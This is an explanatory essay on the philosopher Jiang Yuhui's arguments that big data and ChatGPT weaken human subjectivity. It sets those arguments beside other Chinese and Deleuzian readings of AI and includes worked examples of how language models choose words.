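# Jiang Yuhui on ChatGPT, large language models and the future of human thinking

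## Who Jiang Yuhui is and what the essays respond to

Jiang Yuhui (姜宇辉, born 1976) is a Chinese philosopher from Shanghai who teaches at the city's East China Normal University and writes on French philosophy, film and digital media. Since 2023 he has also written and spoken about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. His most frequent example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. He focuses more on what happens to people who live among such systems than on what the systems can do. He discusses this mostly in terms taken from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995).

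### Career and writings

Jiang took a master's degree at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and a doctorate in philosophy at Fudan University in Shanghai. He is a professor in East China Normal University's School of Politics and International Relations, an unusual post for a specialist in French thought. These details come from the profile printed with *Jiang Yuhui: Finding the Meaning of Life in Practice* (Zhang, 2024), an interview for the newspaper *Modern Express*. According to the same profile, he translated into Chinese Deleuze's *Proust and Signs* and *A Thousand Plateaus*, which Deleuze wrote with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. His own books include a study of Deleuze's aesthetics of the body and, more recently, a philosophy of sound.

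Jiang Yuhui says his early work went from book to book. That changed when he got to know the philosophers Wu Guanjun and Lan Jiang, who could make difficult texts enjoyable for a general audience. According to Zhang's interview, a paper may find 20 readers, while a lecture draws 200 listeners and its recording 20,000 viewers. Jiang Yuhui now presents popular philosophy courses online and edits the Chinese edition of the magazine *New Philosopher*. So his views on AI reach the public through interviews as well as journals, and the two kinds of source differ a good deal in how carefully they are argued.

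Jiang's scholarly work leading up to the AI essays deals with Deleuze and with digital media. In *Believing in This World* (Jiang, 2023), part of a state-funded project on Deleuze and Guattari, he reads Deleuze alongside Kierkegaard and looks for a hidden moment of "absolute negation" in a thinker most readers know for affirming life. In *Vanishing Images* (Jiang, 2023), he writes about digital cinema and ends by looking for ways to rebuild subjectivity in a digital universe. *Persona as Medium* (Jiang, 2024) is about the masks and invented personalities of online life. An author's note to *Fragmentation or Distraction* (Jiang, 2026), an article on the body in the digital age, lists his current fields as the politics of media, the politics of technology and contemporary French philosophy.

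Jiang combines both strands in his main essay on ChatGPT and data, *AI, Big Data and Intensive Machine: Reconsidering Subjectivity in the Information Power Age* (Jiang, 2024). It appeared in the *Journal of East China Normal University (Philosophy and Social Sciences)*, volume 56, issue 2, pages 8 to 19. According to the essay's record, the journal accepted it on 27 February 2024, dated the issue 15 March and put the text online on 8 April. It ran in a column called "Restarting the dialogue between technology and the humanities", which suits the essay because Jiang attempts a history of data using concepts from philosophy. The keywords include "datafied subject", "information power" and "negativity", the last carried over from the work on Deleuze and Kierkegaard.

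Jiang published two more essays on AI the same year. *AI as Machine of Birth* (2024), in the first issue of *New Liberal Arts Education Research* (pages 100 to 114), connects artificial life with philosophies of birth. *Sora as Post Cinema* (2024), in the fifth issue of *Film Art* (pages 3 to 11), is about Sora, OpenAI's program for generating video. *Modern Express* published its interview with Jiang on 4 August 2024. In it, Zhang quotes a remark Jiang made the previous year about ChatGPT prompting people to ask questions, so Jiang was commenting on the chatbot in public well before the long essay came out.

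### How a language model produces a sentence

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The philosophers' disagreement depends on how much one reads into the word "predict".

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The model gives a score to every word in its vocabulary according to how well the word would fit next. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which are often fragments of words.) A real vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of entries, but let this one hold only three, with invented scores: 2.0 for "mat", 1.3 for "floor" and 0.2 for "roof". To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

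P(word) = e^(score of the word) / sum of e^(score) over all words

The three powers are about 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, which add up to 12.28, so "mat" gets a probability of about 60%, "floor" 30% and "roof" 10%. The program could always take the most likely word, "mat", but it usually picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "floor" about three times in ten. If it does, the text becomes "The cat sat on the floor", and the program feeds this longer text back in and scores the possible next words again. It repeats this step hundreds of times to write a long answer. If a full stop has a 50% chance of coming next, the chance of getting exactly "The cat sat on the floor." from the original opening is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%.

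The linguist Yuan Yulin, who teaches in Macau and Beijing, uses a similar cat example to describe the process in *What Exactly Did ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models Do Right?* (Yuan 2025). The model computes each reply afresh from an enormous collection of numbers, the connection weights, rather than retrieving a stored answer. That explains a familiar kind of error, in which a wrong reply is as fluent as a correct one would be. Yuan cites a July 2024 demonstration of OpenAI's search tool, in which a user asked about music festivals in a North Carolina town in August. The tool named a festival and dated it 29 July to 16 August, but the organisers' dates were 29 June to 27 July.

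An earlier article, Yuan (2024), in *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models*, explains how the model arrives at good scores. The model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. From text alone, the vector for "purple" ends up closer to the vector for "blue" than the vector for "red" does. A mechanism called attention then lets each word's vector take in information from other words in the passage. In "The cat avoided the mat because it was wet", attention can pass information from "mat" to "it", so that what the model writes next treats the mat as wet, rather than the cat. Further layers, called feed-forward networks, process the result before the final scoring.

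The program learns its weights during training. It predicts the next word in passages that people wrote, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely next time. Human text contains much besides grammar. Yuan took the first 500 sentences containing the word "table" in a Chinese corpus and picked out 33. From those alone, a reader can learn that tables have legs, tops and drawers, that people make them of wood, stone or iron, that one can eat, write or hide at them, and that hitting your head on one leaves a bump. Because Yuan chose and read the sentences, the exercise shows only that the text contains this knowledge. It doesn't settle whether a model that uses the knowledge understands tables.

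Training on text alone produces a program that continues documents. Given a question, it might well continue with another question, as a printed quiz would. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin lists three stages in making ChatGPT: pre-training on text, supervised fine-tuning, and a reward model. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers that people wrote. For the last stage, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second program learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second program rates highly. The last two stages contribute a lot to ChatGPT's helpfulness and its habit of modestly disclaiming opinions of its own.

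### ChatGPT reaches Chinese philosophers

ChatGPT came to the attention of the wider Chinese public in February 2023, according to Wei, Su and Yao in *Reflections on AI-Driven Educational Change Prompted by ChatGPT*. Some well-known universities abroad banned it, while one in Hong Kong encouraged students to use it. Philosophers reacted within weeks. Xu (2023), in *"The They", "Self-Deception" and Chat Software*, saw it as only the old chatbot combined with deep learning, with no real scientific advance. Others worried about their own profession, as the title of Wu's *Will Philosophers Be Replaced?* reflects.

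The best view of the early debate comes from a round table published in May 2023, with contributions from two Fudan philosophy professors, Wang Xingfu and Wang Jinlin. Both thought the usual discussion of benefits and risks was too narrow for the subject.

Wang Xingfu (2023), in *The Arrival of Post-Anthropocene Civilisation and ChatGPT's Ultimate Question*, asks whether GPT empowers human beings or dethrones them. He argues that earlier technology reached other planets, cells and atoms but changed only the surroundings of human life, leaving thought itself alone, because machines could not handle human language. Philosophers since Leibniz had hoped for an artificial language in which reasoning could become calculation, but the resulting symbolic systems captured the logical relations between statements and little of their content. Machines could handle these narrow languages but not richer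 ones. GPT removed that limit because it works in ordinary language, including its ambiguities. For Wang, a civilisation based on the human brain and natural language thereby loses its foundation, since conversation no longer has to take place between people.

Some of the worries that follow are practical: people may lose work and the dignity that goes with it, students may stop making an effort, and lonely people may prefer a chatbot to company. The deeper worries are that nobody can see how the system arrives at its answers and that people may lose control of it. Wang Xingfu even says that, judged by its behaviour, GPT may fairly count as having human-like consciousness. That conclusion is hasty, because training rewards this behaviour, so a model would talk this way whether or not it was conscious. The argument about control doesn't depend on that conclusion, though, and Wang partly concedes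 this by saying that once a machine can do what people do and also what they cannot, there is no point in arguing over whether it is conscious or a subject. The proposed response borrows from Walter Benjamin, who wanted the burning fuse cut before the spark reached the explosive, and from Andrew Feenberg, who wants the people affected by a technology to have a say in its design.

Wang Jinlin (2023), in *War of the Gods*, argues against the belief that ChatGPT is merely a tool. People commonly treat knowledge and language as instruments too, Wang Jinlin argues, and miss that both make human beings what they are. Aristotle defined man as the animal with *logos*, meaning both speech and reason, and Heidegger called language the house of being. On this view, a new way of producing knowledge or sentences changes its users, whatever they meant to use it for. In response to the objection that a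 model only rearranges existing text by statistics, Wang Jinlin grants that this is correct on the surface, but argues that rearrangement on this scale and at this speed can reveal patterns no one had noticed, which is already a new way of producing knowledge. Wang Jinlin also expected ChatGPT to make fewer factual errors over time, a better prediction than many critics were making in 2023.

The most striking passage compares machine-made phrases entering everyday speech to edited genes entering the human gene pool. Language might become more efficient but less rich, and hardly anyone would notice. The argument is incomplete because the essay offers no measurement of any such loss, and could hardly have had one in May 2023. Its weakest support is Wang Jinlin's quotation from ChatGPT that language will no longer belong to humans alone. This is poor evidence because ChatGPT was trained on human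 writing, including speculation about AI, and then tuned to please its users. Oddly, the same essay warns against taking the chatbot's modest descriptions of itself at face value.

Wang Jinlin's last argument is that people are projecting their own powers onto AI. In the Middle Ages they credited God with those powers, and in modern times they took them back. Now they are handing thinking, deciding and perceiving over to AI, a new god that is harder to depose than an idea because it acts in the world. Both men have since written more on the subject. Wang Xingfu's *Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era* (2025) responds to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, and Wang Jinlin's *Generative Rationality* (2025) offers a theory of how people and models produce knowledge together. The question they shared in 2023 shaped much of what came after: if language and thought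 defined human beings, does a machine that handles language take over part of that definition?

### What "subjectivity" means here

The Chinese word in these debates is *zhutixing* (主体性), usually translated as "subjectivity", though it has little to do with bias. A person with subjectivity thinks, judges and acts, rather than only being measured and acted upon. A woman who chooses a novel because a friend's description made her curious is a subject in this sense. In the bookshop's database, she is also a row of figures, such as pages viewed, seconds spent and likelihood of buying. Both descriptions can be true at once, but trouble starts when the figures begin to determine what she is offered and, eventually, what she wants.

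Chinese authors use the word for "subjectivity" when discussing two different problems. Some ask whether the machine has subjectivity. Li, Bai and Xiong (2025), in *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, review what philosophers have meant by a subject and a person, and deny that generative AI can be either or can bear responsibility as one. Yan, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Navigating Agency Tensions and Governance in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, readily apply the same Chinese word to AI, but they mean its interactivity, autonomy and creativity, and their English title sensibly uses "agency". Jiang's 2024 essay is about the other problem, human subjectivity, which its abstract describes as "gradually disappearing in front of data". On that account, the loss began with big data, before there were chatbots.

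## Why Jiang thinks big data weakens the human subject

In the abstract of his 2024 essay, Jiang argues in three steps that big data weakens the human subject. Generative AI depends on big data, so understanding ChatGPT starts with how data have changed. As data have grown enormously, they have also lost an "original intensity". As that intensity declined, human subjectivity began to disappear. Jiang puts a "perhaps" before the claims about loss, which is wise, because the abstract gives hardly any evidence for its conclusions.

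### From intensive data to the data deluge

The dependence on big data is easy to accept. In *Data Science and Computing Intelligence*, published two years before ChatGPT, Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2020) described deep learning as AI driven by big data and credited it with successes in many industries. Jiang goes further and proposes a "genealogy" of data. Since Nietzsche and Foucault, philosophers have used "genealogy" to mean a history of how a present arrangement came about, usually written to make it look less inevitable.

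Two milestones in this genealogy come from discussions of science. In a 2007 talk, the Microsoft computer scientist Jim Gray said that science had worked by experiment, then theory, then computer simulation, and was now entering a "fourth paradigm" that starts from very large data sets. An astronomer working this way might search a catalogue of hundreds of millions of objects recorded by an automatic survey, without ever using a telescope herself. The second milestone is the "data deluge", the growth of data beyond what people can survey or interpret. Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, welcomed it in 2008, arguing that with enough data, scientists could rely on correlations and do without theories.

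Computer scientists were already writing about a data deluge in 2003, and Gray proposed the fourth paradigm partly as a way of coping with it, so the path from the fourth paradigm to the data deluge doesn't work as a chronology. It makes more sense as a scale of how much is left for people to do. Gray's astronomer still asks the question, while in Anderson's version patterns are found without one. Zhang Yaoming (2025), in *AI and Academic Journals*, adds a stage to the series, crediting generative AI with a "fifth research paradigm" that combines data with models. Zhang's examples, protein prediction and AI-assisted theorem proving, produce results that researchers can examine and use, so they hardly belong to a deluge of data that nobody can interpret.

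The path begins with "intensive data", which English readers may confuse with "data-intensive science", another name for the fourth paradigm. Chinese has different words for the two, *miji* (dense) for the science and *qiangdu* (strength or intensity) for Jiang's data. Jiang doesn't define the term in the abstract, but a hospital ward gives a plausible example. A nurse thinks a patient looks unwell, takes his temperature at three in the morning and gets 39.5 degrees. That single figure changes what everyone does next. A wristband that takes a reading every minute produces 1,440 figures a day, and most of them go into a database without anyone looking at them. There are far more data, but each figure matters less. (The wristband may also catch a fever that the nurse would have missed, so the change isn't pure loss.)

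Jiang wants to correct the view, held by Hegel and Engels, that a change in quantity eventually becomes a change in quality. Chinese readers would recognise this view because their schools teach it as part of Marxist philosophy. It fits the usual account of language models, in which developers add text and computing power until new abilities appear. Jiang accepts that this may happen but thinks that the human subject weakens at the same time.

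### Litres and degrees

Intensity is a term from physics as well as philosophy. If two jugs each hold two litres of water at 40 degrees Celsius, pouring them together makes four litres, still at 40 degrees. Volume is an extensive quantity, made up of parts that add, while temperature is an intensive one, so half the water is just as hot as all of it. If one jug starts at 20 degrees and the other at 60, the mixture averages out at 40.

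Medieval philosophers already discussed such quantities, but in *Difference and Repetition* (1968) Deleuze gives intensity a much larger job. For him an intensity is a difference, and differences of this kind bring things about. The jugs at 20 and 60 degrees can illustrate this too. While they stand apart, heat flowing from the hot water to the cold could drive a small engine. The largest share of the heat that any engine could turn into work is

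1 − (temperature of the cold water) / (temperature of the hot water)

with both temperatures in kelvins. At the start that is 1 − 293/333, or about 12%. After mixing, all the water is at 313 kelvins and the share is zero, although no heat has gone missing. The difference has cancelled itself out. Deleuze sees a general pattern here, in which intensities produce the stable, extended things that people perceive and disappear from view in doing so. He did not mean one more quantity for physicists to measure, though, and he criticised thermodynamics for treating the levelling out of differences as the whole story.

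If the comparison carries over to data, records pile up as litres do, while fewer and fewer of them make anything happen.

### From creative force to electricity

Jiang next traces the history of intensity from a creative force, to the measured force of classical physics, to the "completely domesticated" electricity of the society of control. The sequence reads more smoothly in Chinese because the words for creative power (*liliang*), physical force (*li*), electric power (*dianli*) and political power (*quanli*, which appears in the essay's title) share the character for force. This makes the history more persuasive than it should be, since physical force, electric power and power over people are quite different things.

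Much of this history resembles the one that Tristan Garcia, a French philosopher and novelist, gives in *The Life Intense*, a book about the pressure on people today to live ever more intensely, through anything from exotic flavours to extreme sports. Erkan (2020), in *Tristan Garcia's Electric Ontology*, traces the book's account back to Aristotle, who thought things had a potential to change in quality. The scholastic philosophers of the Middle Ages gave qualities a range of degrees. Descartes then reduced matter to the space it takes up, and Newton explained physical change through measurable quantities. Force still remained mysterious, because nobody could prove that it existed independently, and Garcia calls it "a phantom".

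In the 1740s, electricity was used for entertainment. Garcia (2018), in *What Electricity Has Done to Thought*, describes how Georg Mathias Bose, a young physicist and poet in Leipzig, invited guests to dinner and ran a current through the table until their hair stood on end, while an accomplice worked a hidden generator. In another of Bose's shows, a man kissed a woman connected to the generator and got a shock that nearly broke his teeth. The human body conducted the current in these experiments. Metal later replaced it, experimenters stored charge in jars and batteries, and electricity eventually lit the streets, drove motors and carried images, texts and data. People forgot that their devices were electric, but Garcia thinks they never lost their old intoxication with electricity.

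Jiang's account is gloomier than Garcia's because it treats electricity as the last stage of a taming. Garcia thinks electricity gave modern people a new image of desire, and that the trouble comes when the thrill turns into a duty and routine dulls it.

The idea of a society of control comes from Deleuze's "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990). Deleuze starts from Foucault's account of disciplinary societies, which moved people from one closed institution to the next, such as school, barracks and factory. He thought a looser kind of power was replacing these institutions, one that follows people everywhere and keeps adjusting. For example, permanent training for employees never ends the way school did. He borrows Guattari's example of a city where residents open every barrier with an electronic card. The card may stop working on a certain day or between certain hours, and a computer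 keeps track of where everyone is. The individual becomes a "dividual", whom institutions handle as separate pieces of data. Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) still use a form of the word in *Machinic Subjects*, where they write about "(in)dividuality" as a political technology.

Electricity hardly figures in Deleuze's essay. He pairs energy machines with the disciplinary society and computers with the society of control, so the link between Garcia's electricity and Deleuze's control seems to be Jiang's own. The link is reasonable, because computers encode everything as electrical signals and Deleuze describes the person under control as moving in waves through a continuous network. But it shifts the blame onto electricity. In Deleuze's account, the threat to people is constant tracking and adjustment, which electricity makes possible but does not cause by itself.

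### Have people lost anything?

A concept can lose its force without anyone being worse off. Physicists no longer think about heat as Aristotle did, but hot water still scalds. A thermometer barely cools the water it measures, and engineers used measurements of temperature differences to build better engines. To show that people have lost subjectivity, Jiang would need evidence about people, for instance on whether those whom companies track most closely make fewer choices of their own than others do. The abstract contains no such evidence. A genealogist could fairly answer that the history aims only to show that the present way of treating data is not the only possible one, but that doesn't support the claim that subjectivity is disappearing.

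Garcia's history contains evidence for the opposite, that the spread of measurement produced a stronger idea of the subject, at least among philosophers. On Erkan's account, when physics took intensity out of nature, intensity came to be seen as part of the mind, a magnitude that can't be expressed as a number. Bergson opens *Time and Free Will* (1889) by asking whether one sensation can be two or three times as intense as another, as the psychophysicists claimed, and goes on to defend an inner life that can't be measured.

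Jiang's account, in which data started out intense and have declined ever since, closely fits what Garcia calls "primaverism". The term, partly from the Italian for spring, describes the belief that things are strongest when they start and that whatever develops afterwards "can only decrease in intensity". Garcia treats it as a symptom, found in people whom progress has disappointed and who prize childhood and first experiences above everything later. Jiang's account also makes early data seem better than they were, since states counted people for taxes and conscription long before anyone had a computer.

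More measurement doesn't necessarily mean less subjectivity either. In *Configuring Data Subjects*, Dalmer, Newman-Griffis and colleagues note that data about individuals were once the concern of census-takers and actuaries and are now expected nearly everywhere, but also that people often collect such data about themselves enthusiastically. A runner who records her pace and changes her training is thinking, judging and acting as well as measuring herself. She chose her goal, but riders for a delivery platform that shortens the time allowed whenever they ride faster can't change theirs. Who sets the target, and who can refuse it, matters more here than the amount of data. Drawing on Foucault, Gamez (2023) finds in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self* that digital conditions bring a different mode of subjectivity rather than less of it.

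The timing is also a problem. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to Colin Koopman's *How We Became Our Data* recommends the book for tracing today's data back further than people usually look. Koopman's cases include American birth certificates and personality tests from the early twentieth century. He calls the power at work in them "infopower", a term close to Jiang's "information power". If such records already turned people into data, big data continued an older process, which ChatGPT joined very late.

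ChatGPT therefore plays a surprisingly small part in an argument meant to explain it. Generative AI may depend on big data, but it need not share all of big data's features. Jiang's account of declining intensity would apply just as well to supermarket loyalty cards, and probably better, because supermarkets use them to track individual shoppers and tailor offers to them. A language model learns to continue text from many people's writing and need not have a profile of the person using it. The diagnosis fits chatbots more closely when companies store users' conversations and tailor answers to them, but to make that case, Jiang would have to discuss those services, not just the history of data.

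### Two other readings of AI through Deleuze

In *The Mimesis of Difference*, Jakub Mácha (2025) uses Deleuze's concepts to ask whether language models can make art, and reaches a different conclusion from Jiang's. Deleuze distinguished "bare" repetition, which reproduces the same thing, from "clothed" repetition, in which each new instance varies the ones before it, as in Andy Warhol's rows of near-identical portraits. Mácha finds clothed repetition inside the model. The text goes in as lists of numbers, which the program transforms repeatedly, and each result echoes the previous ones. Mácha suggests treating the numbers themselves as intensities in Deleuze's sense. If that is right, intensity hasn't drained away, because it is present whenever ChatGPT writes a word.

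Mácha's reason is that the values are real numbers, but this is too easy, because lengths and volumes are real numbers too. The program also routinely adds these values, so that 0.3 and 0.5 make 0.8, and litres add up this way but degrees don't.

Mácha is more convincing about what stays fixed. Once training ends, the model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so they resemble Plato's Forms, the unchanging originals that Deleuze wanted to do without. The weights don't wholly determine the output, because a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects it. In the earlier example of the cat, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "mat" from 60% to about 47% and raises that of "roof" from 10% to about 19%. Mácha thinks a machine would have to revise its weights with every prompt to be creative in Deleuze's full sense. He expects updates to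 become steadily more frequent, though he bases this on Moore's law, which is about the number of transistors on a chip.

The artist Anna Ridler had the idea for *Synthetic Iris Dataset* (2023), a work made up of 150 generated flowers, and chose what to show from many results, most of them unsuitable. Mácha therefore counts Ridler as the sole artist, and adds that the audience must also be human, because only a subject can appreciate art. He agrees with Jiang that today's models are not a creative force in themselves, but sees no sign that the people who use them have stopped being creative.

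Sun Wei, a professor of journalism at Fudan University, questions the idea of the subject instead. The Chinese word *shengcheng* appears both in the name for generative AI and in the translation of Deleuze's "becoming", the idea that things are processes before they are fixed beings. Sun (2026) uses both meanings in *On the Generativity of Intelligent Media*, arguing that AI generates texts and also takes part in processes that change people and their surroundings. One of Sun's examples is a phone with an AI assistant that the Chinese company ByteDance released in December 2025. If a parent tells the assistant to pick a present for a child and add it to the shopping basket, the assistant looks up the child's age and interests in its stored data and moves between apps by itself. The parent, phone, apps and data form what Deleuze and Guattari called an assemblage, a grouping that takes shape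 as its parts come together. Sun thinks that subjects are assemblages too, which would mean there was never a self-contained human subject for data to weaken.

Sun then proposes cognitive ability as the test of a subject and concludes that AI systems pass it. This settles the matter by definition, since someone whom an app steers all day would still belong to a highly capable subject, and it leaves out Jiang's worry about who does the judging. That worry still applies to Sun's own material. The messaging app WeChat and the shopping platforms Taobao and Pinduoduo jointly resisted the new phone. Sun explains that they did so mainly because one assistant could gather the data from all their services and gain a monopoly on memory. Sun also cites the media theorist Alexander Galloway, who holds that networks control people through openness and flexibility rather than by restricting their choices,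 much as in Deleuze's society of control. Sun adds that many of these assistants let users keep ownership of their data, but ownership doesn't determine who decides what the assistant does with the data.

Jiang's text allows a reply to both Sun and Mácha. Jiang does not deny in it that machines produce variations, or that people and devices combine in new ways, but objects to what happens to a creative force once someone measures it and puts it to use. A good example is an assistant that turns a parent's thoughts about a present into a filled shopping basket. This reply works better against Sun, who offers no way to tell when an assemblage serves the person in it, than against Mácha, since an artist who rejects most of a machine's output is plainly still judging. Jiang's objection also explains why Jiang no longer trusts the affirmation of life and creativity that most readers look for in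 Deleuze, and turns to a negative "death intensity" instead.

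## What Jiang proposes, and what the other essays and talks add

At the end of his 2024 abstract, Jiang suggests that since the "affirmative life intensity" is struggling, perhaps people should turn to a "negative death intensity". He adds that Garcia, Deleuze and Foucault seem to open three different paths towards it. "Death" here is a philosophical concept, like "nothingness" in other writers, and doesn't mean literal dying. In the interview with Zhang, he tells people to see themselves as the masters of their own lives and regrets that so few of Nietzsche's readers dare to live bravely.

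### What "death intensity" can mean

Kant offers a way to make sense of negative intensity, which sounds odd because even grief is a positive amount of something. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he argues that every sensation has a degree and can fade through smaller and smaller degrees to nothing, as a sung note fades into silence. If a degree is a distance from zero, then every intensity already involves zero.

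Deleuze and Guattari connect this zero with death in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They claim that people experience death all the time, whenever they pass from one state to another. When a student takes a first job, for example, a way of living ends. On this reading, death intensity would be the force of an ending or interruption, which breaks a routine instead of making it more exciting.

Heidegger suggests a different reading. Nobody can die in someone else's place, so facing death shows people which parts of their lives they can't hand over to others. Either reading would fit an argument about data, because an interruption doesn't accumulate as records do, and no program can face death for its user. The abstract doesn't make clear which reading Jiang intends, though Jiang's earlier search for an "absolute negation" in Deleuze points towards the first.

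### Three paths

Jiang calls Garcia's path speculative realism, after a loose movement that took its name from a 2007 workshop in London. Its members reject the view that philosophers can speak only of the world as people experience it. One of them, Quentin Meillassoux, argues that to think of myself as mortal, I have to think that my death doesn't depend on my thinking about it. Garcia begins his main contribution, *Form and Object* (2011), by complaining that the present suffers from an epidemic of things, much as Jiang complains about data. He responds by treating everything as equal at the most basic level, so that a person, a spoon and half a spoon are each one thing. He also describes time as a matter of intensity, with the present having the most presence and events losing presence as they recede into the past.

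The idea of fading is probably the most useful part of this for Jiang. A woman's memory of a quarrel weakens over ten years, while the messages she sent during it stay complete in a database. A person could delete such messages, or let things go. The equality of things is less helpful, because if the woman and her row of figures in the database are equally things, the theory so far gives no reason to side with the woman. Jiang would have to get that reason from the second half of Garcia's book, which deals with living beings, values and death.

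Deleuze took the phrase "body without organs" from a 1947 radio play by Antonin Artaud. He and Guattari object to the organism, the fixed organisation that gives each organ its job, rather than to organs themselves. They compare the body without organs to an egg, in which differences of intensity run from one region to another before a heart or limb has formed. Adults can get closer to this condition by using their bodies in unusual ways, and *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) suggests singing with the sinuses and breathing with the belly, among other things. Using a phone similarly limits the thumb to scrolling and the eye to watching, and a person could refuse to do either for an evening.

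This path is the closest of the three to a set of instructions, and it comes with a warning. Deleuze and Guattari describe drug addicts and others who took their bodies apart too fast and ended up with empty ones. They advise keeping enough of the organism for it to form again each morning, and enough subjectivity to respond to the world. They add that a suicidal collapse is worse than staying organised. Jiang translated the book into Chinese, so he knows the passage well. The passage makes his proposal harder to carry out, because Deleuze and Guattari treat the subject as one of the structures to loosen and recommend keeping only a little of it. Jiang wants more subjectivity, and this path can provide it only if the subject he hopes to recover differs from the one that data systems produce.

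The abstract cites no text for Foucault's "lethal machines", and two parts of his work could fit. One is the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where he contrasts the old right of kings to kill with a modern form of power that manages births, health and length of life, but under which wars fought in the name of survival are bloodier than ever. Lethal machines of that kind would be something to escape from, so it would be strange to propose them as a way out.

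Foucault's 1963 book on the novelist Raymond Roussel, *Death and the Labyrinth* in English, fits better. Roussel built stories by a mechanical rule. He took two French sentences that differed by one letter but meant quite different things, and wrote a story that led from one to the other. In one pair, the *b* of *billard* (billiard table) became the *p* of *pillard* (plunderer). In his novel *Locus Solus*, a scientist injects corpses with a substance that makes them repeatedly act out the decisive moments of their lives. Foucault links the writing method to these machines because both work by repetition and centre on death. The book would suit a discussion of ChatGPT, which also produces sentences by a procedure, but it is a guess that Jiang had it in mind. If he did, people would be left with a writer's task of inventing a rule strange enough to push a machine, or themselves, away from the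 expected sentence.

### Whether data can absorb death as well

In Jiang's history of intensity, people measured a creative force and then put it to work. The same could happen to a negative force. Suppose a listener accepts nine out of ten songs that a music service suggests. In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so each acceptance carries about 0.15 bits and each refusal about 3.3. A refusal therefore gives the service roughly twenty times as much information. Developers tune chatbots in a similar way, using the answers that people reject as well as those they prefer. Many phones also count the hours that their owners spend looking at them, so even switching off can become a statistic.

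Death was among the first things people turned into data. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley published a table based on burial records from Breslau. In the table, 377 of 445 people alive at 40 were still alive at 47, so the odds that a 40-year-old would live another seven years were about five and a half to one. Insurers soon learned to use such odds to set their prices.

Jiang could reply that Halley's table leaves out what it is like to face one's own death, but records of joy leave out the experience too. If an experience escapes measurement because it is more than its record, then the affirmative intensity of life also escapes, and there is no need to turn to death. If recording an experience is enough to bring it under control, insurers did that to death centuries ago. To avoid this dilemma, Jiang would have to show that death differs from joy in some way that matters. Heidegger's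 point might do that, because companies can offer people endless substitutes for pleasure but can't die for them. This would support a modest version of the proposal, in which thinking about death helps people notice what they can't delegate, but it wouldn't show that negativity can resist data systems.

Jiang comes closest to describing a practice in his remarks on loneliness in Zhang's interview, though he doesn't connect loneliness with death intensity there. He says loneliness usually starts passively, when the world shuts someone out. But being shut out can free people from what Heidegger calls "the they", the anonymous crowd in which everyone is alike, and give them a chance to think about their own lives. Jiang calls the result "active solitude", and his example is Rousseau, who chose to withdraw from society late in life. Jiang was a lonely child and resisted with rock music and films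 until he found philosophy, which showed him how he differed from other people and where he could really communicate with them. People can use this kind of negative experience without a theory of intensity. The practice may not suit everybody, though, since a lonely teenager today is quite likely to turn to a chatbot.

### From death to birth

In *AI as Machine of Birth*, published the same year, Jiang (2024) turned to birth, which he says Western philosophers have always neglected. Drawing on books by Anne O'Byrne and Luce Irigaray, he finds three ways of thinking about it. The first treats birth as a pure accident, since nobody chooses to be born and, as Heidegger stressed, nothing grounds that fact. The second comes from philosophers of life, who answered Heidegger by treating birth as endless creation. The third is Irigaray's, which takes up an ancient Greek idea of the interval and focuses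 on the distance between the child and the mother's body.

Jiang sees all three at work in research on artificial life, along with a danger he calls "prefabricated life". Chinese readers know the word *yuzhi*, "prefabricated", from the factory-made dishes that restaurants reheat. Nothing in a prefabricated life would be accidental, because someone would have decided its purpose in advance. As a possible remedy, Jiang suggests reactivating the inner experience of birth trauma, which might reawaken subjectivity. Since nobody remembers being born, the suggestion makes more sense as a metaphor for any painful separation after which people have to manage for themselves.

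In the interview, Jiang applies the idea to AI. People fear it, he says, partly because they project a male image onto it and see an enemy, a flood or a wild beast. He asks why AI couldn't be like a mother, who accepts her children and nurtures all kinds of possibilities. Humanity could even be born again through AI, he suggests, painfully, as every baby comes out crying. This idea had made him slightly more optimistic that year, "no longer purely negative and pessimistic". A year later the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also compared AI to a mother. Hinton wanted developers to give AI maternal instincts so that it would protect people once it was more intelligent than they are, while Jiang is interested in what people might become.

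Jiang's word for the maternal body, *muti*, is also a common Chinese name for the Matrix, the system in the 1999 film that keeps people in pods and feeds them a simulated world. The image can therefore suggest nurture or captivity. Irigaray's interval is a good way to tell them apart, because a child has to be able to leave. A company that earns money from the time people spend with its chatbot has a reason to keep them from leaving. Irigaray also objected to philosophers who treated women as a container for others, and a mother who exists to accept and nurture comes close to being such a container.

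Jiang's mood does change, but the argument changes less than it seems to. Birth trauma has the same role as death intensity, which is to wake people up through a painful break. The purpose of the pain is easier to explain with birth, because something comes after it.

### Sora and the "weak image"

A negative potential also appears in Jiang's writing on film. In February 2024, OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world. Its examples included a man whose bites left marks in a burger, though the company admitted that the program got breaking glass wrong. In *Sora as Post Cinema* (2024), Jiang asks whether such a program is a tool for artists or a scientific model of the world. As art, it fits what critics call post-cinema, the moving images made since digital media replaced film. As science, it relies on coherence, which means that objects keep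 their shape and place from one frame to the next. Critics call the spectacle and excess of post-cinema "neo-baroque". Jiang thinks Sora falls further into this problem, even though coherence appears to solve it. That is plausible, since a program that keeps every detail consistent can produce endless convincing spectacle.

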